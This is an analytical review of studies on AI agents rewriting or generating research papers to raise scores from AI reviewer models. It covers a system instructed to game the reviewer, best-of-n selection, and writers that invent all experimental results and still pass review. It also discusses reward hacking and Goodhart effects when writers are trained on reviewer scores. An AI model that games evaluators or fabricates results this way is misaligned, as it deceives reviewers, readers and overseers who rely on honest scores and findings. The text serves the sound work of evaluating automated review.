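In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite most of a paper's text for up to eight rounds. In each round, the agent read the reviews of the current version, planned changes, edited the paper and obtained three new reviews. It kept the new version only if the scores and comments together had become more favorable. It could not change tables, figures, equations or numerical results. This method used far fewer reviews than Kaneko's search, but the agent could change much more text and use the reviewer's comments as well as its scores.

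The team tested the system on a benchmark of more than 500 recent preprints. Average scores rose from 3.80 to 5.27 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, from 4.18 to 5.42 with Sonnet 4.5, and from 5.12 to 6.03 with GPT-5-mini. The mean gain was 1.21 points, and about three quarters of papers gained at least one point. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. For papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as tests on a single dataset, scores leveled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, below the 6 that means marginal acceptance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the reviewers remain somewhat sensitive to substance however a paper is worded. That seems right for eight rounds, but a longer search might raise scores further.

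On a subset of the papers, the team compared its system with three simpler methods.

| Method | Text it could change | Rounds | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | Whole paper | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Paraphrase search, as in Kaneko | Abstract | 8 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary revising agent | Whole paper | 8 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Full gaming system | Whole paper | 8 | 1.53 | 1.02 |

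The ordinary revising agent's result matters most for research pipelines. The agent used the same model, number of rounds and number of reviews as the gaming system, and it achieved more than half of that system's gain without instructions to game the reviewer. A developer who builds a revision loop in good faith can therefore expect the score to rise by roughly half a point to a point even if the research doesn't change. Loops such as the one in *AppliedScientist* also run new experiments, so some of the rise may reflect better research, but a rise of this size is not evidence that it does.

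The agent is an imperfect model of a careful author, because it made a fixed set of common changes, some of which the gaming system also used. But many pipelines prompt the writing model to address each of the reviewer's objections, and in that respect they resemble the gaming system more than the control.

One paper in the study tested its method on two datasets. The first review gave it a 3 and criticized it for using too few. After the rewriting, with the same datasets and results, the paper scored 6 and the review praised its "comprehensive experimental validation". The new review still called the experiments narrow in scope, but it raised the ratings for soundness and contribution, as well as presentation, from 2 to 3 out of 4. Across the study, a separate model that compared the reviews rated the criticism as harsher in about 16% of the rounds in which the overall score rose.

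Yang and colleagues also tested whether the scientific content had stayed the same. Three people compared 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original, and by their ratings only 20 pairs had the same content. On a scale from 0 to 2, the experimental setups scored 1.93 for sameness, but the conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97. The team concludes that the framing changed and the science stayed intact, which is too generous because a paper's claims are part of its content. Even with the same evidence, a new claim may be more or less accurate than the one it replaced, and the comparison did not assess which.

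Hatzel and colleagues found a more limited effect when they ran ten rounds of review and revision on papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, the review platform for major computational linguistics conferences. One version of the loop allowed only cosmetic changes, while another allowed even fabricated results. To measure how much scores vary by chance, they also had the reviewer score the unedited papers ten times. Scores rose significantly for at most 35% of papers. This figure can't be compared directly with an average gain, since a paper's score can rise without the increase being statistically significant, but it suggests that even ten rounds don't reliably raise the scores of many papers.

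### Changing the reviewer

A held-out reviewer would have detected only part of these effects. Kaneko gave the optimized papers to reviewer models that were not used in the search. The original papers averaged 2.7 across the five conferences' scales. The search raised this average by 1.5 to 1.8 points under the reviewer that guided it and by 0.5 to 1.1 points under the others. About 30% to 60% of the gain remained, depending on the model, with an average of half. The rest must have come from preferences specific to the guiding reviewer or from scores that were high by chance and that the search had kept.

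Some of the gain that remained under a new reviewer may not have come from the search. The paraphrases in Kaneko's baseline, which used no feedback, raised scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, so any rewording might have produced a good part of that gain.

Yang and colleagues found a similar proportion. On the papers they used for this test, the mean gain was 1.42 points from the reviewer that guided the optimization and 0.88 points from a different one, but results varied widely. Papers optimized against GPT-5-mini gained only 0.13 points with Sonnet 4.5, while papers optimized against Sonnet 4.5 gained 1.93 points with Sonnet 4, more than the 1.20 they gained with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of optimization depending on the held-out model.

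Kaneko's experiment changed only the abstract, yet scores rose by about 1.6 points under the guiding reviewer and 0.8 under a held-out model. Similar gains from a pipeline therefore wouldn't show that half of the improvement is real. Scoring papers with a second language model can reveal the part of a gain that depends on the first model's peculiarities, but it can't distinguish better research from wording that both models like. The test is more useful when the held-out score doesn't rise at all, because then the pipeline has probably not improved the papers much.

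Scores on papers that nobody had rewritten also suggest that language models share preferences that people lack. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other, human scores at 0.18 with each other, and AI scores at only 0.15 with human scores. If people and models were measuring the same thing with independent errors, the correlation between a model and a person would be about 0.30 (the square root of 0.49 × 0.18), twice the observed figure. With only 60 papers, the difference could be due to chance.

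### Feedback without selection

A larger study, *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026), found that feedback from a reviewer hardly helped. It built a collection of 4,200 manuscripts from 120 ICLR 2026 papers, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper many times under instructions to preserve the reported evidence, and five models reviewed the results.

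Some rewrites presented one aspect of a paper more favorably, and others presented the same aspect less favorably. On average, the favorable versions scored 0.16 points above the original and the unfavorable ones 0.14 below. The difference of 0.30 points is fairly small. Because both versions came from the same original, it estimates the effect of favorable versus unfavorable wording without mixing in differences between papers.

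When the rewriters could revise the whole paper at once to make it more favorable, the score gains depended on which model did the rewriting. A single pass by Opus 4.8 raised scores by an average of 0.29 points, while one by GPT-5.5 raised them by 0.02. Under a stricter review prompt, which included an instruction not to reward presentation for its own sake, the gains were 0.46 and 0.05. Across the study, the strict prompt lowered the scores of rewritten papers by 1.36 points, but it did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to wording.

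The team then tried a second pass, with or without a review to guide it. For Opus 4.8, the total gain after two passes was 0.40 points with the review and 0.41 without it, or 0.56 and 0.62 under the strict prompt. GPT-5.5 also gained slightly less with the review. These differences are small enough to be noise, so the safest reading is that the review made no difference. A third pass without a review added little for Opus 4.8.

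Feedback seemed to matter much more in the experiments by Kaneko and by Yang and colleagues than in the rhetoric study. The most likely explanation is that their systems produced several versions and used the scores to choose which to keep. The rewriter in the rhetoric study read one review and wrote one new version, which was used whether or not it scored higher. The rewriter also had instructions to tone down anything the review called overstated. If this explanation is right, the pressure on the score comes mainly from discarding low-scoring versions and less from reading the reviewer's comments. The results from the ordinary revising agent in Yang and colleagues' study don't show whether the explanation is right, because they did not run a similar agent that revised for eight rounds without seeing reviews.

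The reviewers in the rhetoric study were also generally newer and may be harder to influence. But GPT-5-mini was a reviewer in both studies. With the standard prompt, it rated papers 0.47 points higher after one pass by Opus 4.8 and 0.12 points higher after one pass by GPT-5.5, compared with 0.91 points higher after up to eight rounds in the gaming system. So even with the same reviewer, the gain varied with the amount of optimization and the model that did the writing.

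### Regression to the mean

In the rhetoric study, low scores tended to rise and high scores tended to fall. The table shows the average change in score after one rewriting pass meant to make the whole paper more favorable. It groups the same papers first by the AI reviewer's score for the original, and then by the average human rating.

| Rating of the original paper | Change, grouped by the AI reviewer's score | Change, grouped by human rating |
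|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +1.42 | +0.28 |
| 4–5 | +0.51 | +0.23 |
| 6–7 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| 8–10 | −0.88 | +0.20 (fewer than five papers) |

Regression to the mean could explain why the lowest-scoring papers gain the most in the first column of changes, even if weak papers are no easier to inflate than strong ones. A paper's score depends partly on luck, including how its authors happened to phrase things, and many of the lowest-scoring papers were unlucky. A new version is unlikely to be as unlucky, so these papers rise on average even if the rewriting does nothing useful. The highest-scoring papers fall for the same reason.

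If the scores of two equally good versions of a paper correlate at r, papers that start d points below the average should rise by about (1 − r)d after a neutral rewrite. With a correlation of 0.7, papers that start two points below the average would gain about 0.6 points without getting any better.

Human ratings don't share the random errors in the AI reviewer's scores, so the pattern mostly disappears in the second column of changes. Rewrites that presented papers less favorably also usually raised the scores of papers that had started between 1 and 3, which is further evidence of regression to the mean. Li, Wang and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, along with the limits of the scale, since a paper with the lowest score can't go any lower.

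Regression to the mean affects the other experiments to different degrees. It can't explain the average gain of 0.45 in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, because the 60 papers were a random sample, in which scores that were too low or too high by chance should roughly balance. Kaneko used only papers that the reviewer model had scored below half of the maximum, so some rise was to be expected. The ordinary paraphrases used as a baseline were also scored anew, and their gain includes any such rise. They gained 0.4 points on the ICLR papers, while the guided search gained 1.0 to 2.2, so regression to the mean can account for only a minor part of the search's gain.

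Li, Zhang and colleagues found that their method succeeded on more than half of the papers that the AI reviewer initially rated below 4, but on less than 30% of those it rated between 4 and 7. They infer that AI reviewers are especially unstable on papers they judge unfavorably. Regression to the mean predicts the same difference, and the two explanations can't be separated without a baseline of unguided rewrites. Their overall success rate is less vulnerable to this problem because they chose papers by the conferences' decisions, not by the reviewer model's scores.

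Yang and colleagues argue that their gains are far too large to be noise, since repeated reviews of the same paper differed by a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28 points. This rules out luck in the reviewing, but not luck in the wording, because the text was the same in every repeat. A better check is the single rewrite in their comparison, which gave every paper fresh wording and raised scores by 0.33 and 0.25 points. Regression to the mean therefore probably explains no more than about that much of the gaming system's gains of 1.53 and 1.02 points.

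### Clear writing is part of quality

The main objection to these experiments is that clearer writing makes a paper better, so a reviewer may be right to give the rewritten version a higher score. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* replies that the rewrites serve the AI reviewer's preferences rather than the substance of the work, and that they make papers more alike: the abstracts and introductions of the rewritten papers were 6.5% more similar to each other than those of the originals. But this added similarity doesn't rule out that the individual papers also became clearer.

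If the reviewers were rewarding clarity, the presentation rating should have risen most. In the successful cases of Li, Zhang and colleagues, the ratings for soundness and contribution rose more. In the rhetoric study, changes in the overall score were only weakly related to changes in the presentation rating, and usually more closely related to changes in soundness or contribution. Clear text must sometimes help a reader recognize a sound method, but that can't explain why two datasets seemed too few in one version of a paper and comprehensive in the next.

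The best evidence for the objection comes from *APRES*, Meta's revision system, because it asked people which version was better. The team first searched for a rubric whose scores predicted how many citations a paper would receive within a year. Its predictions were off by about two citations on average, compared with nearly five for predictions from human review scores. The system then revised papers for up to 120 steps to raise their scores on this rubric, with the results tables locked.

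In the human test, machine learning researchers compared 364 original papers with their revisions, without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair. A majority preferred the revision in 79% of pairs, and all three did in 48%. All three preferred the original in 3%. The revisions won 74% of individual votes. So heavy optimization of the text against a language model's score can produce papers that experts like better, and not every gain from rewording is an error by the automated reviewer.

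The result has limits even as evidence about presentation. People compared only the original with the final version, so the papers may have been at their best some steps earlier. The test also didn't include an ordinary edit by a language model, which people might have preferred to the original almost as often. The team fitted the rubric to citations, so it differs from a reviewer's overall rating, and a system that optimizes for acceptance might make changes that people like less.

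The test provides little evidence about correctness, because participants chose the version they thought read better, and a false result can read better after a good edit. *APRES* concedes that its rewriter may have introduced subtle inaccuracies despite its instructions, for example by describing a method in a way that no longer matches the experiment. A reader who has only the two manuscripts could easily prefer the inaccurate description because it is simpler.

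With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, rewording raised the rubric scores of papers near the borderline of acceptance by 3.33 points and those of clearly rejected papers by 2.98. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rejected papers gained more, 3.34 points against 2.86. *APRES* notes that the rejected papers still ended with lower scores, and concludes that rewriting is less effective against deep flaws in method or results. But the rejected papers also started lower, and they gained about as much as the better papers. If some of them had been rejected because their results were wrong, the revision would have raised their scores without correcting those results.

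## Experiments in which revision also adds results

A system that can run code might fix a paper whose experiments are too narrow or whose results are wrong, which rewriting alone can't do. A higher reviewer score may then reflect better research. But the reviewer still reads only the manuscript, so it may also give a higher score for a new table that isn't based on a sound experiment.

### Five rounds of new experiments

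*AppliedScientist* tested a loop of this kind on 30 ICLR papers, 25 rejected and 5 borderline acceptances, all with public code that runs on a single GPU. In each round, an agent received the manuscript, the code and criticisms. It could edit the code, run experiments, add comparisons with other methods, search the literature and rewrite the text. It had to keep the paper's central contribution, so it recorded a criticism as unresolved if the only way to answer it was to replace that contribution. Five rounds took about nine hours and cost about $65 per paper.

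After each round, an automated reviewer searched an index of about a million papers for related work and scored the new manuscript. It had no access to the code or to earlier versions, reviews or scores, so it couldn't give a paper credit merely for responding to the last review. The agent, however, received both the reviewer's score and its comments. With the reviewer's best configuration, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with mean human ratings on 650 ICLR papers.

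The team compared three sources of criticism. In the main condition, the agent used the conference's human reviews for the first revision and the automated reviewer's feedback for the other four. In another, it used the automated reviewer's feedback for all five. In the control, it had the same tools but no reviews, only a fixed prompt to criticize its own manuscript and list improvements. The two conditions with reviews ended at nearly the same score, and the control improved much less.

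In the rhetoric study, by contrast, giving the rewriter a review made no difference. Comments may be more useful to an agent that can run experiments in response. But they also show the agent what this reviewer rewards, and the same reviewer scored the control. A held-out reviewer could have helped separate the two explanations, but the team used one only in the main condition. If the held-out reviewer's scores had risen as much in the control, the advantage of reviews would have come mostly from catering to the guiding reviewer.

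The held-out reviewer was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which *FARS* used to compare research pipelines. The table compares the original papers with the best revision of each.

| Reviewer | Mean score, originals | Mean score, best revisions | Gain | Originals at 6 or above | Best revisions at 6 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding reviewer | 5.37 | 6.53 | 1.16 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Stanford reviewer | 5.50 | 6.15 | 0.65 | 3 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

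By these figures, about 56% of the gain remains when the reviewer changes (0.65 / 1.16). *AppliedScientist* concludes that the improvements are "genuine gains in paper quality" and not the result of optimizing for a single reviewer.

### Picking the best of five versions

Each round built on the previous version, whatever its score. The team then reported the highest-scoring of the five revisions, and this selection makes a large difference to the result.

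The appendix lists every score the guiding reviewer gave to ten randomly chosen papers and their revisions. The originals average 5.3, and the five successive revisions average 5.0, 5.1, 5.8, 5.7 and 5.8. The best revision of each paper scores 6.6 on average, a gain of 1.3 points over the original. The last revision gains only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance because the standard error is about 0.4.

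Individual papers' scores varied a good deal. One paper scored 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7 in successive rounds. Across the ten papers, the five scores of a single paper had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The highest of five random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Even if revision did nothing on average, this much variation would put the best of five versions more than a point above a typical one, which is as large as the whole reported gain.

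Some of the variation in score must reflect real differences in quality, because one round of revision can break something that a later round repairs. A developer who keeps the best-scoring version may well end up with a better paper than one who keeps the last, though the difference in score would overstate the improvement. Selection also can't explain all of the rise in scores, because the later revisions of the ten papers scored higher on average than the originals, and the team reports a steady rise over the rounds for all 30.

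The last version's score is the fairer measure of what the loop achieved. On the ten papers, that score rose by 0.5, no more than Yang and colleagues' ordinary revising agent gained by rewording alone.

### What the second reviewer adds

The figure of 56% depends on two scales that may not be comparable. The guiding reviewer gives a whole number from 1 to 10. According to Jiang and Ng's *Tech Overview*, the Stanford reviewer rates a paper on seven dimensions, such as originality, soundness of experiments and clarity, and combines the ratings with a linear formula. Jiang and Ng fitted the formula to human scores for 150 ICLR 2025 submissions. A fitted formula's predictions vary less than the scores it predicts, especially if the fit is loose. The fit is probably loose here, because the tool's rank correlation with a single human reviewer is only 0.42 (two human reviewers correlate at 0.41).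 An improvement that a person would reward with a full point might therefore raise the Stanford score by much less.

Dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the original scores roughly corrects for the reviewers' different scales. For the ten papers in the appendix, that standard deviation is 0.95 points with the guiding reviewer and 0.62 with the Stanford reviewer. The gains for the full set are then 1.22 and 1.05 standard deviations, so the Stanford gain is about 86% of the guiding reviewer's gain, compared with 56% before the correction. But two of the ten papers account for most of the spread in Stanford scores, so the 86% figure is no more reliable than the 56% figure. The gap between them mainly shows how much the result depends on the choice of scale.

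It is also unclear whether the "best revision" in the Stanford figure is the version that the guiding reviewer scored highest or the one with the highest Stanford score. In the first case, the Stanford score is a fair second check, but in the second case, selection has inflated the gain of 0.65 as well. However, the team reports that the average Stanford score also rose over successive rounds, which picking the best version can't explain.

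The two reviewers agree much less about individual papers. Of the ten in the appendix, seven gained on the Stanford scale, two lost and one stayed the same. The paper with the largest gain from the guiding reviewer, from 4 to 7, gained only 0.6 points from the Stanford reviewer. The paper with the largest gain from the Stanford reviewer, from 4.3 to 6.9, gained one point from the guiding reviewer. The correlation between the two gains is about zero, so there is no sign that the reviewers were responding to the same improvements, though ten papers are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

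Even if the 56% figure were reliable, it would not show whether the gains are genuine, because about half of the gain from rewording alone also carried over to other reviewer models. The Stanford reviewer works from the PDF, so it can't check the code behind a new table.

### Objections that disappeared and objections that stayed

*AppliedScientist* also counted how many criticisms the revisions resolved. It separated weaknesses of execution, such as missing comparisons, unsupported claims or unclear writing, from weaknesses of the idea, meaning a lack of novelty or significance. The revisions resolved 128 of 150 execution weaknesses (85%) but only 2 of 18 idea weaknesses (11%).

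This contrast is the best argument for the team's conclusion. The objections to novelty mostly persisted through five rounds. If the manuscripts had only become more persuasive, those objections should have faded too, because a skilled writer can make a modest idea sound original. The team also checked by hand the 17 idea objections that remained in the final reviews. Fourteen cited specific earlier work, and all 23 of the cited papers existed, were relevant and supported the objection. The loop also ran real code, and running more experiments is the obvious way to fix many weaknesses of execution.

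One example in the appendix shows how valuable such a revision can be. The paper studies backdoor attacks on image models, in which an attacker trains a model to fail whenever a certain trigger appears in the input. The revised version adds that the trigger covers a tenth of the image and so reduces output quality even in a model that nobody has attacked. It divides the 76.4% loss on the paper's measure of image quality into 30.4 percentage points from the covered area and 46.0 from the attack. If these numbers are right, the revision corrected a real measurement error in the original version.

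The figure for idea weaknesses is low partly because the agent had instructions not to replace the central contribution. In two cases, no revision could have answered the objection, because the earlier work that the reviewer cited was a previous version of the same paper. The reviewer also based its judgments of novelty on a literature search, which the agent couldn't influence, so those objections stayed. It judged execution mainly from the manuscript, which the agent could edit, so objections that rested on the agent's own account of its work mostly disappeared. This pattern would appear whether the experiments were sound, careless or invented.

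*AppliedScientist* does not state who decided that a weakness was resolved. It says the reviewer kept its novelty objections until the final round, which suggests that a weakness counted as resolved once the reviewer stopped mentioning it. But a reviewer with no memory may drop an objection by chance. A paper can lack many comparisons that a reviewer might ask for, and two reviews of the same version may well name different ones, whereas an objection that the idea is too close to earlier work is likely to come up each time. Reviewing each original paper twice would have shown how many objections disappear without any revision.

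The paper also describes no check of the new results against the code or logs. The reviewer's prompt instructs it not to audit code because other reviewers handle that, but the loop has no other reviewers. Before finishing, the reviewer checks the statements in its own review against the manuscript and the literature, which can't reveal whether an experiment took place. Its review of the backdoor paper praises the breakdown of the loss as "arithmetically consistent", but invented numbers can also be consistent. The team manually checked objections that the reviewer kept, although the 128 that disappeared needed checking more. It is therefore unknown whether the added results are correct. The agent kept its code and results from every round, so an audit would be possible.

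### Papers with no experiments behind them

A paper can score well even if none of its experiments took place. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a cycle of research, review and revision. Their system wrote 100 papers on the same topics as 100 real ICLR submissions, but to save time it predicted all the results instead of running the experiments. DeepSeek-R1 played three referees and an area chair, and a paper passed if their average rating was at least 6.

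The machine-written papers scored 6.21 on average and the human ones 5.94. The reviewer accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human ones. In pairs with the same keywords, the machine-written paper scored higher 66% of the time and lower 26%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also gave the machine-written papers higher average scores on the topics they reviewed.

To check the scores against human judgment, the team took the 15 pairs with the largest score differences, where the machine-written papers led by about 0.8 points on average. Two people judged each pair without knowing which paper was machine-written. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments and the machine-written one in 10, with 3 ties. The sample is too small to show that people prefer the human papers, but it doesn't support the reviewer's large preference for the machine-written ones. The judges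 also read only the manuscripts, so they too could have credited invented results.

The system then revised the papers that had scored below 6, changing only the text. The average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for the 22 machine-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for the 35 human papers with available source files. Because the team had picked these papers for their low scores, regression to the mean should produce some rise even without revision. At most, it should return each group to the average for all papers of its kind, a rise of 0.42 points for the machine-written papers and 0.27 for the human ones. Regression could therefore explain the whole 0.30-point gain for the machine-written papers, but probably not all of the 0.36-point gain for the human papers.

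Three other models scored the machine-written papers before and after revision. The scores rose by 0.19 points with Qwen3, by 0.10 with GPT-4o and not at all with Gemini. These models were not used to choose the papers, so regression to the mean should affect their scores less. Their average gain was about a third of the gain in DeepSeek-R1's scores. They had also rated the original papers at 6.0 to 6.1, so the low original scores came mainly from the reviewer that rejected the papers.

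Papers that failed again were revised further, up to five times in all. Every machine-written paper passed within two revisions. Each revision got a new set of reviews and a single passing score was enough, so luck must have helped some papers pass. By the end, the reviewer had accepted 100 papers with no experiments behind them.

About 5% of the human papers never passed, and their average score rose only from 5.49 to 5.61 over five revisions. The real conference reviewers had given these papers middling ratings, and ICLR had accepted one of them. Li and colleagues found that low-scoring human papers often dealt with subjects such as bias, risk and limitations, and they attribute the low scores to an aversion to critical statements. An objection that persists through every revision can therefore reflect a reviewer's bias, which makes the manual check of novelty objections in *AppliedScientist*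 more important.

Li and colleagues also tested whether revision had fixed the problems the reviewer raised. The first reviews of the 22 machine-written papers contained 250 comments, and 117 of them did not recur in the reviews of the revised versions. Two members of the team compared the relevant passages for those 117 comments, and in 81 cases both judged the revision an improvement. The team set aside 56 comments that rewriting could not resolve and reports a rate of 47%, or 81 of 174. However, subtracting 56 from 250 leaves 194, which would make the rate 42%.

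The other 36 of the 117 comments, or 31%, disappeared even though the two judges did not agree that anything had improved. If the same share of the 128 execution weaknesses counted as resolved in *AppliedScientist* had disappeared this way, only about 89 of the original 150 would reflect real improvements, or 59% instead of 85%. The two systems are too different for this to be an estimate, and an agent that can run experiments may well fix more of what its reviewer criticizes. But it shows how far off a count of resolved weaknesses could be if it depends on what the reviewer no longer mentions.

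### Comparison with the authors' own revisions

ReviseBench, the benchmark in *Can AI Revise Research Papers with Human Review Feedback?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gives a model a paper and its human reviews. The model revises the paper once, without receiving a new review, and can change the experiments as well as the text. The benchmark measures success by comparing the result with the camera-ready version that the paper's authors prepared for publication, without using a reviewer score. Even the best models won less than 10% of these comparisons.

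This doesn't contradict the gains in *AppliedScientist*, because a revision can be better than the original and still worse than what the authors would have done. The authors know the work and usually have much more time, and newer models may already do better than those in the benchmark. But the authors' own revision is a reference point that doesn't depend on what the reviewer scores highly. Running a revision loop on these papers and comparing each round's version with the authors' revision would show whether the gap closes as the reviewer score rises.

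Luo and colleagues also list common faults in the models' revisions, including changes that were too small and "potential data fabrication". The models had no reviewer score to raise, so optimizing against one did not cause these faults. In a revision loop that uses such a score, fabricated results could raise it.

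## Experiments that train a writer on the score

When a model trains on the reviewer score, any feature that earns undeserved points becomes more likely in every paper it writes afterward, including papers that no reviewer scores. Selecting or revising drafts of one paper doesn't have this effect on later papers.

Random error in the reviewer's scores also affects training much less than it affects best-of-n selection. Over thousands of training examples, the error raises the scores of one kind of writing about as often as another, so it largely cancels out and the model learns the traits that the reviewer consistently scores highly. These include real merits, such as a clear account of the method, but also any traits that a stable bias rewards.

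### How CycleResearcher learns from reviews

*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained one model to review machine learning papers and another to write papers that the first would score highly. The reviewer, CycleReviewer, is Mistral-Large-2, an open 123-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on human reviews of 4,189 ICLR 2024 submissions. It simulates several referees, from the harshest to the most favorable, and returns their average overall score.

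On held-out papers, CycleReviewer's score differed from the average of the human referees by 0.92 points, while a single human referee differed from the average of the others by 1.16. The comparison favors CycleReviewer because its score averages several simulated opinions, which makes it less likely to be extreme than one person's rating.

The team built the writer by fine-tuning open models with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters on 12,696 accepted papers. The writer receives a list of references with their abstracts and writes an outline and text for each part of a paper in turn. It runs no experiments. The team discloses that it had the writer invent all of its results to speed up training.

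Each round of training on the reviewer's scores had four steps:

1. The team took a third of a collection of 4,152 reference lists from recent papers.
2. The writer produced three papers from each list.
3. CycleReviewer scored the papers. The highest-scoring of the three became the preferred example and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.
4. The team trained the writer for one pass through these pairs, and the updated writer produced the papers for the next round.

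SimPO, the training method, is related to direct preference optimization. For each pair of papers, it minimizes −log σ(r₁ − r₂ − γ). Here r₁ and r₂ are proportional to the average log probability per token that the writer gives to the preferred and the rejected paper, γ is a fixed margin, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the writer becomes more likely to produce the preferred paper relative to the rejected one. The loss does not depend on the size of the gap between the two papers' scores, so a pair whose scores differ by a tenth of a point counts as much as one whose scores differ by two points.

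A second term in the loss rewards the writer for assigning a high absolute probability to the preferred paper. When the team removed this term, the papers became repetitive and full of errors, and their average score fell to 4.91, so CycleReviewer can detect severely degraded text.

With both terms, training on the reviewer's scores raised the 12-billion-parameter model's average from 5.12 to 5.36. A version without the repeated rounds reached 5.21. The gains may be small partly because the team shortened the papers to fit in memory. The fine-tuning examples averaged 28,000 tokens, but at this stage the team kept only the first 18,000 for the smallest model and 10,000 for the larger ones, which probably removed much of the experiments and conclusions.

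Generating 100 papers instead of one and keeping the best raised the average score from 5.36 to 7.02. That gain of 1.66 points is about seven times the gain from training, so CycleResearcher's highest scores mainly reflect best-of-n selection.

### What other reviewers thought of the papers

Following the ICLR guidelines, three experts in natural language processing each read ten of these best-of-100 papers and ten papers by an early version of The AI Scientist, all anonymized. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues later scored six public CycleResearcher papers with a different automated reviewer, DeepReviewer (*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, 2025). The table gives the average overall scores, all on scales from 1 to 10.

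| Papers | CycleReviewer | People | DeepReviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, early version | 4.31 | 3.6 | 3.30 |
| CycleResearcher, single drafts | 5.36 | – | – |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 | – |
| CycleResearcher, six public papers | – | – | 3.92 |
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 | – |

CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted conference papers, while human reviewers scored them 1.6 points below. Three experts scored the selected papers and ICLR referees scored the accepted ones, so the experts may have been stricter. But even a 1.6-point difference in strictness would only make the two groups equal.

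The comparison with The AI Scientist avoids this problem because the same experts rated both systems. They gave CycleResearcher's selected papers a lead of 1.2 points, less than half of the 2.7-point lead that CycleReviewer gave them. The experts did not rate unselected drafts, so it is unclear how much of the 1.2-point lead came from selection. CycleReviewer gave single drafts a lead of 1.05 points. If the experts would have given them the same lead, selecting the best of 100 papers raised the experts' scores by only about 0.15 points, compared with 1.66 points for CycleReviewer's scores.

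Much of the drop from 5.36 or 7.02 to DeepReviewer's mean of 3.92 may come from a difference in scale, since DeepReviewer also rated The AI Scientist's papers about a point lower than CycleReviewer did. CycleResearcher's lead over The AI Scientist shrinks from 1.05 points for single drafts under CycleReviewer to 0.62 under DeepReviewer. With only six papers, whose scores ranged from 3.00 to 5.00, that decrease could easily be chance.

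The samples may not be comparable either. Miyai and colleagues warn that developers often choose which papers to make public. If the six papers were among CycleResearcher's best, they should be compared with the best-of-100 papers, whose 2.7-point lead mostly disappeared when the reviewer changed.

None of these scores measures correctness. The writer had invented every result, so the papers' experimental claims had no support whether they scored 5.36 or 7.02. Training may also have made the invented results more convincing. If three papers contain different made-up results, the one with the most plausible results will tend to score highest, and the writer learns to produce more like it.

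One limitation Weng and colleagues list is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. They propose to reduce it by updating the reviewer along with the writer. That could correct a reviewer's bias toward certain phrases, but it wouldn't help the reviewer detect invented results.

No known 2026 study trains a writer on reviewer scores for whole papers and tracks correctness during training. Several 2026 projects, including *PaperCritic* (2026) and *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026), instead use reinforcement learning to train the evaluator. The closest evidence about writers comes from shorter texts.

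### Research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. A language model extracted a research goal and a rubric of ten requirements for a good plan from each of 6,872 accepted machine learning papers. The writer, Qwen3-30B, was given only the goal, and a frozen copy of the same model graded each plan using the rubric. The grader counted a requirement as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines on matters such as specific detail, overlooked flaws and cost. The reward was the share of requirements met.

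For each goal, the writer produced eight plans, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average. In early trials, the plans became much longer. A longer plan is more likely to mention any given requirement, and language models tend to give longer text higher grades. The team therefore penalized plans longer than 750 words.

Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans from the trained model with plans from the original model for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average rating of 7.89 out of 10, up from 7.31 for the original model. Nobody carried out the plans, but this is good evidence that optimizing a score assigned by a language model can produce research writing that experts judge to be better.

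The experts read plans from step 100 of training. During training, Goel and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the plans with the same rubrics. Its scores rose with the training grader's until about step 120. After that, the training grader's scores continued to rise, but Claude's no longer kept pace. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect the weaker grader wrongly rewarded. They used Claude's scores to choose the model from step 100, so the experts rated no plans from after the two graders' scores diverged.

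Claude's scores are only a rough guide to expert judgment. A majority vote of Claude and two other leading models had an agreement of 0.30 with the experts who judged the plans, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The split at step 120 is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the plans got worse.

The plans improved overall, but there is stronger evidence of a Goodhart effect on one guideline, efficiency in cost and effort. The training grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude rated them as less efficient. The experts' judgments fit Claude's. They chose the trained model's plan only 36% of the time when asked which was more feasible and had fewer unnecessary steps. They also found its plans slightly less clear to carry out.

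Goel and colleagues trained without a KL divergence penalty. In a test with a smaller writer, removing the penalty raised the share of requirements met, as judged by Claude, from 23.3% to 29.7%. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts much like early stopping. It can limit over-optimization, but it also holds back a writer that could still improve.

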